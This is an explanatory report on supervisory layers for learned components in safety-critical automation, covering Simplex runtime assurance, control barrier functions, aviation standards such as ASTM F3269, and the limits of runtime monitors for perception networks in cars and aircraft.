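# Supervisory layers and human intervention for AI in safety-critical automation, and why rare, unforeseen failures persist

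## What is a supervisory layer, and what would it mean for it to bound failures?

A supervisory layer oversees an automated system to catch its failures. It can be an automatic monitor, a person who can step in, or the organisation that runs the system. Older machinery has had such layers for decades. Reactor trip systems shut down a nuclear reactor when a temperature or pressure leaves its permitted range, protective relays disconnect a faulty power line, and chemical plants have separate shutdown systems in case the normal controls fail.

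Those systems monitor a few physical quantities with known limits. Cars, aircraft, industrial plants and power grids increasingly also contain learned components, which are parts of the control system whose behaviour comes from training on data. These are harder to monitor. For example, a car may use a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, but no gauge shows when the network has missed one. Engineers therefore surround the network with monitors, simpler backup controllers and people, and hope that the combination is safe even though nobody can guarantee that the network alone is.

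### Why a learned component resists verification

For ordinary safety-critical software, engineers write requirements as "shall" statements, break them down into smaller ones, write code for each, and check that every piece of code traces back to a requirement and that the tests have exercised all of it. Aviation certification depends on this process. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why it fails for trained networks. A network's intended behaviour emerges from its training data, not from "shall" statements. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mean nothing to a human reader, so nobody can trace a requirement to them. The check on test thoroughness also fails, because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single input exercises 100% of the network by the traditional measure.

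Retraining makes this worse. When developers retrain a learned component to improve it, its weights change, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways these systems differ from conventional software.

Aviation has so far kept learned components out of the most critical functions. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 limits early applications to parts below the two highest levels of criticality. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft industry standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which engineers presented to the US regulator, sets the same limit and excludes components that keep learning in service. The standard was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group in charge, later gave 31 December 2026 as its target.

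Runtime assurance is the usual way to use a learned component in a more critical role. It keeps the system safe in operation with a monitor and a fallback, instead of proving the learned component correct beforehand. The fallback is the simpler controller or action that takes over when the monitor intervenes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, engineers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety verification. The paper also warns that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

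*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to "long-tail faults", which are individually very rare but of many kinds. Training never eliminates all of them. A monitor simple enough to verify can catch some, but the paper calls the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck.

### The layers over a self-driving car

In a driverless taxi, a learned driver turns sensor data into a trajectory, which is a path and speed for the next moments. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies what the learned driver proposes. The Next Web (2026) reported that Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a collision checker with its own perception that can veto a planned trajectory. When a checker like this rejects a trajectory, the fallback might be emergency braking or a controlled stop. Engineers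 use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that the car should reach when it cannot continue.

Waymo (2026) describes its validation layer as AI-based, which departs from using a simple monitor whose behaviour engineers can prove. A learned monitor may well detect more than a simple one, but it brings back some of the verification difficulty that the monitor was meant to remove.

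The next supervisory layer is a person. Zoox (2025) has a trained safety operator in each test car who watches and can take control immediately, which engineers call a takeover. Nobody can do this in its robotaxi service, where remote staff never drive. They can only offer remote assistance, which means advising the car while it keeps control of its own driving. Aviation may be heading the same way. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a new issue of its guidance, which for the first time explores operations where the human is remote or not present at all. The agency also holds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training, alerts, override and recovery.

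The operating organisation sits above all this. It decides where the cars drive, which software they run and when to take them off the road. Zoox (2026) judges its safety over the operating domain, the driving software, the vehicle and the company's own operations together, and clears a system only if the combined estimate meets its targets. (It does not publish the figure that its fleet currently reaches, The Next Web noted.)

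The last layer is the regulator. In May 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, began investigating sudden, unexpected braking by Zoox vehicles that had led to rear-end collisions. It counted four crashes and three injuries, and closed the case with a recall.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which works afterwards or through policy to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives. A recall, for example, is a form of oversight and cannot undo the crash that prompted it. Monitors and safety operators ready to brake provide control, regulators mostly provide oversight, and operating companies provide some of each.

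### Demands, coverage and false alarms

A demand is a hazardous situation in which the supervisory layer must act to prevent an accident. For example, if the learned driver plans a path through a cyclist it has not detected, that is a demand on the monitor. Coverage is the share of demands in which the layer prevents the accident.

A supervisory layer covers a failure only if it detects the problem early enough for intervention to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A monitor that first detects the wall at that moment is correct but has still failed on the demand.

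A false alarm is the opposite mistake, an intervention without a demand. Even one that causes no collision matters, because operators may respond by switching the system off, which leaves it with no coverage. F-16 fighters carry a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

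All of these quantities are specific to an operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) that a system is designed and approved for. A coverage figure from dry suburban streets in daylight does not apply to a city in sleet.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) uses a slightly different set of three measures: the safety that a monitor adds, the hazard that remains despite it, and the performance that the system loses because of it. The last is needed because a monitor that always kept the car parked would leave no hazard but make the car useless. The safety gain can also be negative, meaning that the monitor makes the system more dangerous than it was without one.

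### The accident rate

All this fits into one equation:

accident rate = rate of demands × (1 − coverage) + rate of accidents that the layer itself causes

It is a plain version of a result that Littlewood and Rushby derived for protection systems in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems. One was a software trip system of about 100,000 lines of code, which was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, and the other was a much simpler hard-wired system. They add up failures to act and needless actions, each weighted by the loss it causes. The demand rate multiplies only the failures to act, because needless actions can happen at any time, and almost all of the time there is no demand.

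Suppose a driverless car meets one demand every 10,000 km, and its supervisory layer has 99% coverage. Over a million kilometres, the car meets 100 demands. The layer handles 99 of them, and one ends in an accident.

False alarms also cause accidents. If the layer brakes needlessly once every 5,000 km, and one in a thousand of these brakings leads to a rear-end collision, that adds 0.2 accidents per million kilometres, for a total of 1.2. If engineers then raise coverage to 99.9% without changing the false alarm rate, the total falls to 0.3. Missed demands fall tenfold but accidents only fourfold, and false alarms cause most of the accidents that remain. If engineers raise coverage by making the monitor more sensitive, the extra false alarms may reduce or cancel the gain.

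Small differences in coverage also matter a lot when coverage is high. A layer with 98% coverage lets through twice as many accidents as one with 99%.

This arithmetic relies on the assumption, which Littlewood and Rushby make explicitly, that demands arrive independently and at a steady rate. That may be close enough for a reactor, but the first snow of the winter can bring a fleet of cars a month's worth of demands in one morning, affecting every car in the city at once.

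It also uses one number for coverage across all demands, but 99% coverage might mean near-certain success on the easy ones and near-certain failure on a hard 1%. Opening service in a new city or at night changes the mix of demands, which changes coverage even if the monitor stays the same. Retraining the learned driver can do the same, because the driver's weaknesses determine which demands reach the monitor.

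Severity is also left out, so a scraped bumper and a death each count as one accident unless the analyst weights accidents by their consequences, as Littlewood and Rushby do.

Finally, measuring coverage requires counting the demands. A monitor detects demands only indirectly, through signs its designers chose, such as an object closing in too fast or a reading outside its plausible range. A sign can appear when there is no demand, or fail to appear when there is one. If these errors are frequent, the intervention logs are a poor record of how many demands occurred, and the measured coverage is wrong.

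### Three things "bound" can mean

When someone claims that a supervisory layer bounds failures, it is worth asking which kind of claim this is.

A bound on failures may be a proof under stated assumptions. A car heading for a wall can stop in time if the square of its speed is no more than twice its braking deceleration times the distance left. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. A monitor that always brakes before the car gets closer than that will prevent every collision with the wall, whatever the learned driver commands. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs 100 metres, so the proof for dry road no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Such a proof guarantees zero collisions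 while its assumptions hold, but it doesn't bound the collision rate when they fail.

The bound may instead be a statistical upper limit, such as "fewer than one accident per million kilometres, with 95% confidence". Such a limit comes from testing or experience in service and requires no theory of why the system works, but the test conditions must match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Rushby think that random testing can credibly support failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 demands, provided that each test case occurs exactly as often as it would in real operation. That requirement is very hard to meet for driving. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of situations on real roads, so any measured failure rate only approximates the true one.

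The claim may instead be that failures will happen but none can do more than a certain amount of harm. A shuttle that cannot exceed 30 km/h has at most a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 60 km/h. Collins Aerospace limited the possible harm in a similar way when it chose a first neural network to take through certification with the US regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network only recommends a cruising altitude and the pilot decides. Excluding learned components from the most critical aircraft functions is also a bound of this kind. The great advantage of such a bound is that nobody has to predict how the network will fail. The disadvantage is that it works by giving the network less to do.

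Deriving an accident rate from a proof requires knowing how often the proof's assumptions fail on real roads, which is a statistical question. With the proof, the uncertainty lies in the ice, the sensors and the brakes rather than in the learned component. This is often a big improvement, because engineers know much more about brakes than about neural networks.

### Rare is not the same as unforeseen

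A tyre bursting at motorway speed is rare, but engineers foresee it. They can estimate how often it happens, rehearse it on a test track and give a monitor a pressure sensor. An unforeseen failure is of a kind that the designers did not list, test for or equip a monitor to detect. It may not be rare, but its frequency is unknown because nobody is counting it.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows the difference. On 12 May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled several times. An onboard monitor was checking for faults in one of the data buses that carry readings between the aircraft's systems. Its designers had assumed that any roll rate above 40 degrees per second was implausible and therefore a sign of a faulty bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while as they tried to recover.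 Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did not fail. It followed its specification, which was wrong for this situation.

Zoox concedes that a metric based on likelihood and severity is not enough for rare collision-avoidance scenarios, so it also tests the robotaxi on a set of scenarios in which it must at least match a competent human driver. This is a sensible remedy for rare events, but it can do little for unforeseen ones, because someone has to think of each scenario before adding it to the set. Zoox also runs simulations that search for the conditions in which a collision is most likely. These can find combinations that no one wrote down, but only of things the simulator contains.

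Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either limits set in advance or a human who judges in real time. Limits set in advance may miss a hazard that nobody identified, which leaves the human to deal with it. But in its concept paper, EASA expects learned systems to fail in ways not yet known, and warns that the people using them may not have the training to recognise such failures or respond.

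In the equation, an unforeseen hazard is a demand with coverage close to zero. The car in the earlier example faces 100 listed demands per million kilometres with 99% coverage, so it has one accident per million kilometres, ignoring false alarms. If it also faces one unlisted demand per million kilometres that the layer cannot handle, the accident rate doubles to two per million kilometres, but tests of the listed demands still show 99% coverage.

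## How does a monitor take control from a learned component, and what can be proved about it?

The usual design for letting a monitor take control is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify protects a system that a complicated controller normally runs. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it around the turn of the century. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and quote Sha's summary, using "simplicity to control complexity".

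### The switch and the return

The advanced controller does the normal work and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. The fallback is simple and verified. A decision module, made up of a monitor and a switch, chooses which of them controls the system. In a self-driving car, the advanced controller is the learned driver, and the fallback may do nothing except brake to a stop. The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

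1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The decision module calculates whether the fallback could still keep the car safe if it had to take over at the next check.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the fallback now, while there is still room to recover.
5. Once the car is well clear of danger, the switch may return control to the advanced controller.

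The calculation in step 2 checks more than whether the car is safe at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule right now, and the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep to the rules for all time. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

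A safe set has to be "forward invariant", which means that a system that starts inside it and follows the controller never leaves it. A fallback that can steer as well as brake has a larger safe set than one that only brakes, because it can recover from more states, so the monitor can wait longer before it intervenes. But steering is much harder to verify, so designers often accept a smaller safe set in return for a fallback they can verify.

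This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works. The decision module blocks any command that would take the car into a state from which the fallback could not keep it safe, whether the command came from a neural network, a buggy program or a person.

The ground-collision system on the F-16 has protected people. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

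If the switch returned control to the advanced controller as soon as the car was back inside the safe set, that controller might push the car straight out again, and the two controllers could alternate many times a second. Engineers call this chattering and usually prevent it by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away.

### Braking for an obstacle

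Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the moment the monitor detects the danger and the moment the brakes bite. The distance it needs is:

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20 × 0.3 + 400 / 12 = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m

The monitor must therefore detect the wall and trigger the brakes by the time the car is about 39 metres away. If it does, the car stops in time, whatever the learned driver commands.

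On a slippery road the same brakes may slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car still travels 6 metres during the delay, but braking now takes 66.7 metres, for a total of about 73. A monitor designed for the dry road will still trigger at 39 metres. When the brakes engage, 33 metres remain, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

The monitor triggers when its designers intended, but the brakes no longer deliver the minimum 6 m/s² that the proof assumes. No alarm sounds because the monitor doesn't measure grip.

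The designers could assume 3 m/s² at all times, but the car would then brake for anything in its path within 73 metres, even on dry roads. They could keep the 39-metre threshold and limit the speed to about 14.5 m/s (52 km/h), which would make journeys slower. They could also add a sensor that estimates grip, but the proof would then depend on that estimate being right.

### What a machine-checked proof requires

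Engineers at NASA have proved the general Simplex argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the advanced controller as a black box. They use one condition, M, under which the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge, and another, G, that the fallback needs in order to succeed. For the car, M might be "the wall is farther away than the trigger distance" and G "the wall is at least one stopping distance away". Anyone who wants to prove such a system safe then has to show that:

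- at the start, the system is safe and either M or G holds;
- whatever the advanced controller does between two checks, the system stays safe, and if M has stopped holding, G still holds;
- from any state in which G holds, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The 39-metre trigger distance above is enough only if the monitor acts at exactly the right instant, but a real monitor checks at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, and the learned driver may accelerate during that time. To allow for both, with an acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the trigger distance has to grow to about 42 metres.

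Slagel and colleagues found a similar requirement while proving that one drone can follow another without coming too close. The proof works only if the time between checks is no longer than the follower needs to brake from its top speed to its minimum speed. They report that they found this limit through the verification, which is a good argument for doing such proofs.

They also prove a version in which the fallback can return control to the advanced controller. It may do so only in states where M holds again, so the advanced controller never takes over in a state that would have triggered the switch.

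The black box must still stay within some limits, however. The drone example assumes that both aircraft stay within known speed limits, and the car example assumes a maximum acceleration. An engine or motor can often guarantee such limits physically, but the proofs depend on them.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

The Simplex switch is abrupt, since the learned driver has full control up to the trigger distance and none after it. A safety filter instead changes a command only if it is unsafe, and then by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

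Engineers often build such filters with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every step, the filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin h may shrink at a rate of at most α × h. When h reaches zero it cannot shrink at all, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays inside. More general versions replace α × h with another suitable increasing function of h.

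For the car, ignoring the delay, h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or d − v²/12. If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at the rate −v − va/6, and the inequality becomes:

a ≤ 6 × (αh/v − 1)

With α set to 1 per second and the car travelling at 20 m/s, the filter allows acceleration of up to 3 m/s² at 63 metres from the wall. At 53 metres, the car may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s at 43 metres, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33 metres it must brake at its maximum of 6 m/s². The required braking therefore increases gradually. With a larger α, the filter overrides the learned driver later and then brakes harder.

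Finding h took one line of algebra here, but it can be very difficult for an aircraft near mountains or a car among other cars. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative for systems with a known backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard. Designers define a small set of clearly safe states, and the monitor calculates whether the manoeuvre would bring the system from its present state into that set.

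A filter is smoother than a switch, but it relies on equally strong assumptions. The 6 in the inequality is the same assumption about the brakes, so on a slippery road, where the car cannot brake that hard, the filter will allow speeds too high for the car to stop in time.

### Proving that the monitor detects the obstacle

All of this assumes the distance to the wall is known. On a real road, the monitor has to detect the obstacle first, and it cannot simply rely on the learned detector whose mistakes it is meant to catch.

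Perception Simplex, a design that Ayoosh Bansal, Lui Sha and others published in 2024, gives the monitor its own detector. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a classical algorithm that groups the returned points into objects by their geometry. There is no training involved, so the designers could work out when the algorithm must succeed. For an obstacle of height y at distance x, detection is certain if:

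y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and on the algorithm's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be.

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. At 39 metres, the guarantee then covers obstacles at least 0.6 metres high, which is just enough for the car on the dry road. It covers an obstacle 0.5 metres high only within 30 metres, so the car must drive no faster than about 17 m/s (62 km/h) to stop in that distance. Perception Simplex derives its maximum safe speed from this kind of reasoning. The algorithm may well detect lower objects too, but the proof does not cover them.

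The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and the monitor can respond only with a full stop.

In Synergistic Simplex, which followed in May 2026, Bansal and colleagues let the learned driver revise an unsafe action before the car brakes. The safety layer sends back the constraints that the proposed action would violate, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car brakes.

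They prove that the action the car finally takes always satisfies the safety constraints, under three assumptions:

- Sound verification: if the checking procedure approves an action, the action really does satisfy the constraints.
- A safe action always available: the car starts in a set of states from which the safety layer can always produce a verified safe action, and that action keeps the car in the set.
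- Operation inside the validity domain: the safety layer is working within its stated limits, so that sound verification and the availability of a safe action both hold in the current situation.

The proof has three cases, because the car's final action is always the original proposal, the revised proposal or the fallback's action. The car carries out a proposal only if the check has approved it, and the check is sound, so any proposal it carries out is safe. The fallback's action is safe because a safe action is always available.

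This covers one decision at a time. To keep the car safe for a whole journey, the constraints must also exclude actions that are harmless now but lead to a state the fallback cannot recover from.

### Why unforeseen failures escape the proof

Given a model of the car, its sensors and its surroundings, engineers can prove mathematically that verification is sound and that a safe action is available. Whether the real car is inside the validity domain depends on how well the model matches the road on a particular day, so engineers cannot settle it by working on the model.

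If the road is slippery, the fallback's braking no longer keeps the car in the set of recoverable states, so no safe action is available. If mud covers part of the lidar, an obstacle may return too few points to register, so the check may approve an action that drives the car into it. In both cases the car has left its validity domain, which is defined as the situations in which the other two assumptions hold.

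The same reasoning applies when an unforeseen event makes the car take an action that violates the constraints. Either the check was unsound or no safe action was available, because the theorem rules out such an action in all other cases. Both conditions put the car outside the domain, so no accident can refute the theorem. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often the car will be outside the domain.

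The constraints may also omit the hazard. A car can satisfy every constraint about obstacles ahead and still stop where a lorry will hit it from behind, so the accident happens even though the theorem holds. One could count a complete list of constraints as part of the validity domain, but the problem of unlisted hazards would remain.

Designers already know about some of the ways a system can leave its domain. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still. Their guarantee still holds if an obstacle moves away from the car, so it can apply to a motorway with a barrier between the directions of travel. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, which is one of the main things a city car must handle.

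Designers can turn parts of the validity assumption into checks. A lidar can test itself for dirt, and a car can slow down when the temperature falls below freezing. Designers can also build uncertainty into the model, as Hobbs and colleagues suggest, for example by proving the car safe for every deceleration between 3 and 8 m/s². These measures help, but each one deals with a departure that somebody anticipated. Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs are meant to work without a list of anticipated departures, but they have other difficulties.

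### The price of caution

A monitor that allows for bad roads, late detection and slow sampling will often intervene when nothing is wrong. These interventions cause some rear-end collisions and make the car less useful. Bansal and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed a parked obstacle on a road without traffic, in daylight and clear weather. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's path.

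| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

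The Perception Simplex safety layer prevented every collision when the obstacle was in the car's lane, and the run ended with the emergency stop. It also stopped the car in nine runs out of ten when the obstacle was in the next lane and there was no collision to prevent. Its detector has no information about lanes, so it treats any nearby obstacle as a threat. The system would keep a car from hitting parked vehicles, but unnecessary stops would make the car of little use on a street where people park.

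Synergistic Simplex did better because its safety layer uses the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept constraints and replan, so the researchers tested that feature separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 nuPlan runs.

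These experiments show that the mechanism works as the theorem describes, and they quantify the needless stops. They are not evidence about accident rates on real roads, because the researchers chose conditions inside the validity domain. The lidar in CARLA also measured only twice a second, so a car at 20 m/s would travel 10 metres between measurements.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs, and using lane estimates there breaks that rule. Bansal and colleagues argue that using such an output is acceptable if the function that produces it is independent of the function the safety layer protects, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They prove that an output feeding into the obstacle detector would not qualify, since one fault could then defeat both the detector and its monitor.

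Lane detection passes this test, but it may still fail at the same time as obstacle detection because both use the same sensors. Suppose that a lane fault corrupts the driving plan half the time and misleads the safety layer half the time, and that a missed obstacle corrupts the plan 80% of the time. If both detectors fail together, the plan goes wrong 90% of the time with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex. The percentages are invented, but their ordering follows from the paper's formulas. The paper places this double failure outside the guarantee of either design. That is formally correct, but fog can make both detectors fail, and in those conditions Synergistic Simplex gives less protection than Perception Simplex in exchange for its smoother ride.

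Another approach is to have several learned controllers and use the fallback only when none of them is suitable. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to choose among lane-keeping networks according to the weather, time of day and road features. The monitor uses trial runs to estimate how likely each network is to violate the safety specification in the current conditions, and picks the least likely. In two simulated driving scenarios, this was safer and performed better than methods that ignore the conditions.

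This guarantee is only relative, though. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues bound how much worse the learned monitor can be than the best monitor of the same mathematical form. If that best monitor is poor, the learned one will be too. The monitor can also respond only to conditions that its designers chose to describe.

### How aviation uses runtime assurance

Aviation has written the Simplex idea into an industry standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) revises a first edition from 2017, and ASTM, an international standards body, lists it as active. The standard mainly addresses drones but allows use on crewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through normal aviation assurance, including learned components, bought-in software and, in one appendix, the human pilot, who is licensed but may be disoriented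 or unconscious.

The standard adds an input manager to the basic Simplex design, which checks data before the monitor uses them. It rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees, for instance, and compares independent measurements. The standard also requires two boundaries. The monitor switches to the fallback when the aircraft crosses the inner boundary, and the runtime assurance system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. The distance between them must leave time for detection, switching and recovery, and the designer must quantify each delay.

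ASTM uses "coverage" to mean a region of operating conditions, not a share of demands. A point belongs to the region only if some monitor can detect misbehaviour there and some fallback can recover from it. According to the standard, the system bounds the aircraft's behaviour only inside this region, and the designer is responsible for keeping the aircraft there. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if there are gaps, the designer must develop new monitors and fallbacks or prohibit operation there.

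This engineering requirement makes the validity-domain assumption explicit, which is much better than leaving it implicit. But the designer defines the region by the dimensions he or she considers relevant, such as speed, control authority or sensor range. If a condition that nobody considered relevant turns out to matter, the aircraft can be in the middle of the region on every dimension and still be in a situation that the analysis never covered.

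Certification under the standard is still demanding, because the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If a learned component performs a task whose failure could destroy the aircraft, these parts must meet the highest level. ASTM also tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate, to prevent chattering, and not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

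Regulators have been slower than the standards body. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap lists runtime assurance as a research topic, not an established method, and raises three questions about it. Did the designers build the monitor's evaluation model correctly? If the backup system can guarantee safe performance, why is it not the primary system? How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

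The question about the backup is easy to answer in many cases, because a fallback that only brakes cannot drive anyone to a destination. The other two questions are harder and are largely the validity-domain problem again. The FAA deals with learned components project by project, starting with less critical functions. In 2024 it suggested that internationally agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

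*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a final report in the US transport department's repository, assessed runtime assurance among other techniques. It concluded that using AI safely in critical systems still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommended new AI-specific standards.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or collaborate with them. The proposal excludes more autonomous systems, where an automatic monitor and fallback would matter most. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for each part of aviation.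 Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both regulators as still developing their guidance, so a manufacturer that follows F3269 is using a recognised engineering practice but has no assurance that a regulator will accept it for a critical learned component.

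## Can a monitor tell when a learned component is out of its depth?

A monitor that checks distances and speeds will miss some errors, because a learned component can misread a scene without breaking any physical rule. Suppose a car's camera network reads a 50 km/h sign as 80. The car speeds up smoothly and keeps a safe distance from everything around it, so the monitor does not intervene.

It is hard to write a rule that detects when a learned component is out of its depth. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers can check this simply by comparing the robot's braking distance with a laser's distance reading. The paper warns that a similar rule for raw camera images may be far too cautious or impossible to run. Developers train a network to read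 speed-limit signs because they cannot write down which patterns of pixels mean "50". The network's own confidence cannot replace such a rule, because networks can be wrong with high confidence.

### Three families of monitor, tested on runways

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort the available monitors into three families and test one from each on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

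- A domain check tests whether the system is inside its operating domain, often using sensors that the network does not use. Here it compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the limits of a normal approach. The rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them.
- A novelty detector looks for inputs that are statistically unlike the training data, which researchers call "out-of-distribution". This one measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
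- An error predictor looks for signs of failure in the network's internal values or its output. This one recorded the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside them.

The first two can run before the network does, while the error predictor has to wait for the network to process the image.

The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the network as wrong if the box it drew overlapped the true one by less than 70%. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

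| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Share of rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Domain check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Novelty detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error predictor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the network had classified them correctly. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of rejections that were real errors. Random rejection would have scored about 20%, because the network was wrong on about 20% of images. The domain check and the novelty detector did only slightly better. Rejecting as many images at random as all three monitors did together would have left errors on about 12% of the images, compared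 with 10.5% with the monitors.

This is a little unfair to the domain check, which is meant to reject images from outside the approved conditions even when the network is right. The novelty detector was also deliberately simple. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

They then damaged the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The novelty detector caught many more errors, but often by rejecting nearly every image. With the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. The error predictor rejected too few images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the predictor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. The predictor depends on the network's internal values, so inputs that cause errors in the network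 can also cause errors in the predictor.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A novelty detector is useful only if networks do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks can also get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right.

A network can be right about an unusual input. One image classifier was right on 94% of ordinary test images, and still on 80% after their brightness was doubled. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

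A network can also be wrong about a familiar input. The same classifier misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they had assembled the test data and knew which images were unusual. They ran 54 combinations of network and test data. In the most favourable ones, the unusual images showed objects that the network had no category for, so every answer it gave about them was wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the combinations. It did worse when the unusual images were distorted or maliciously altered.

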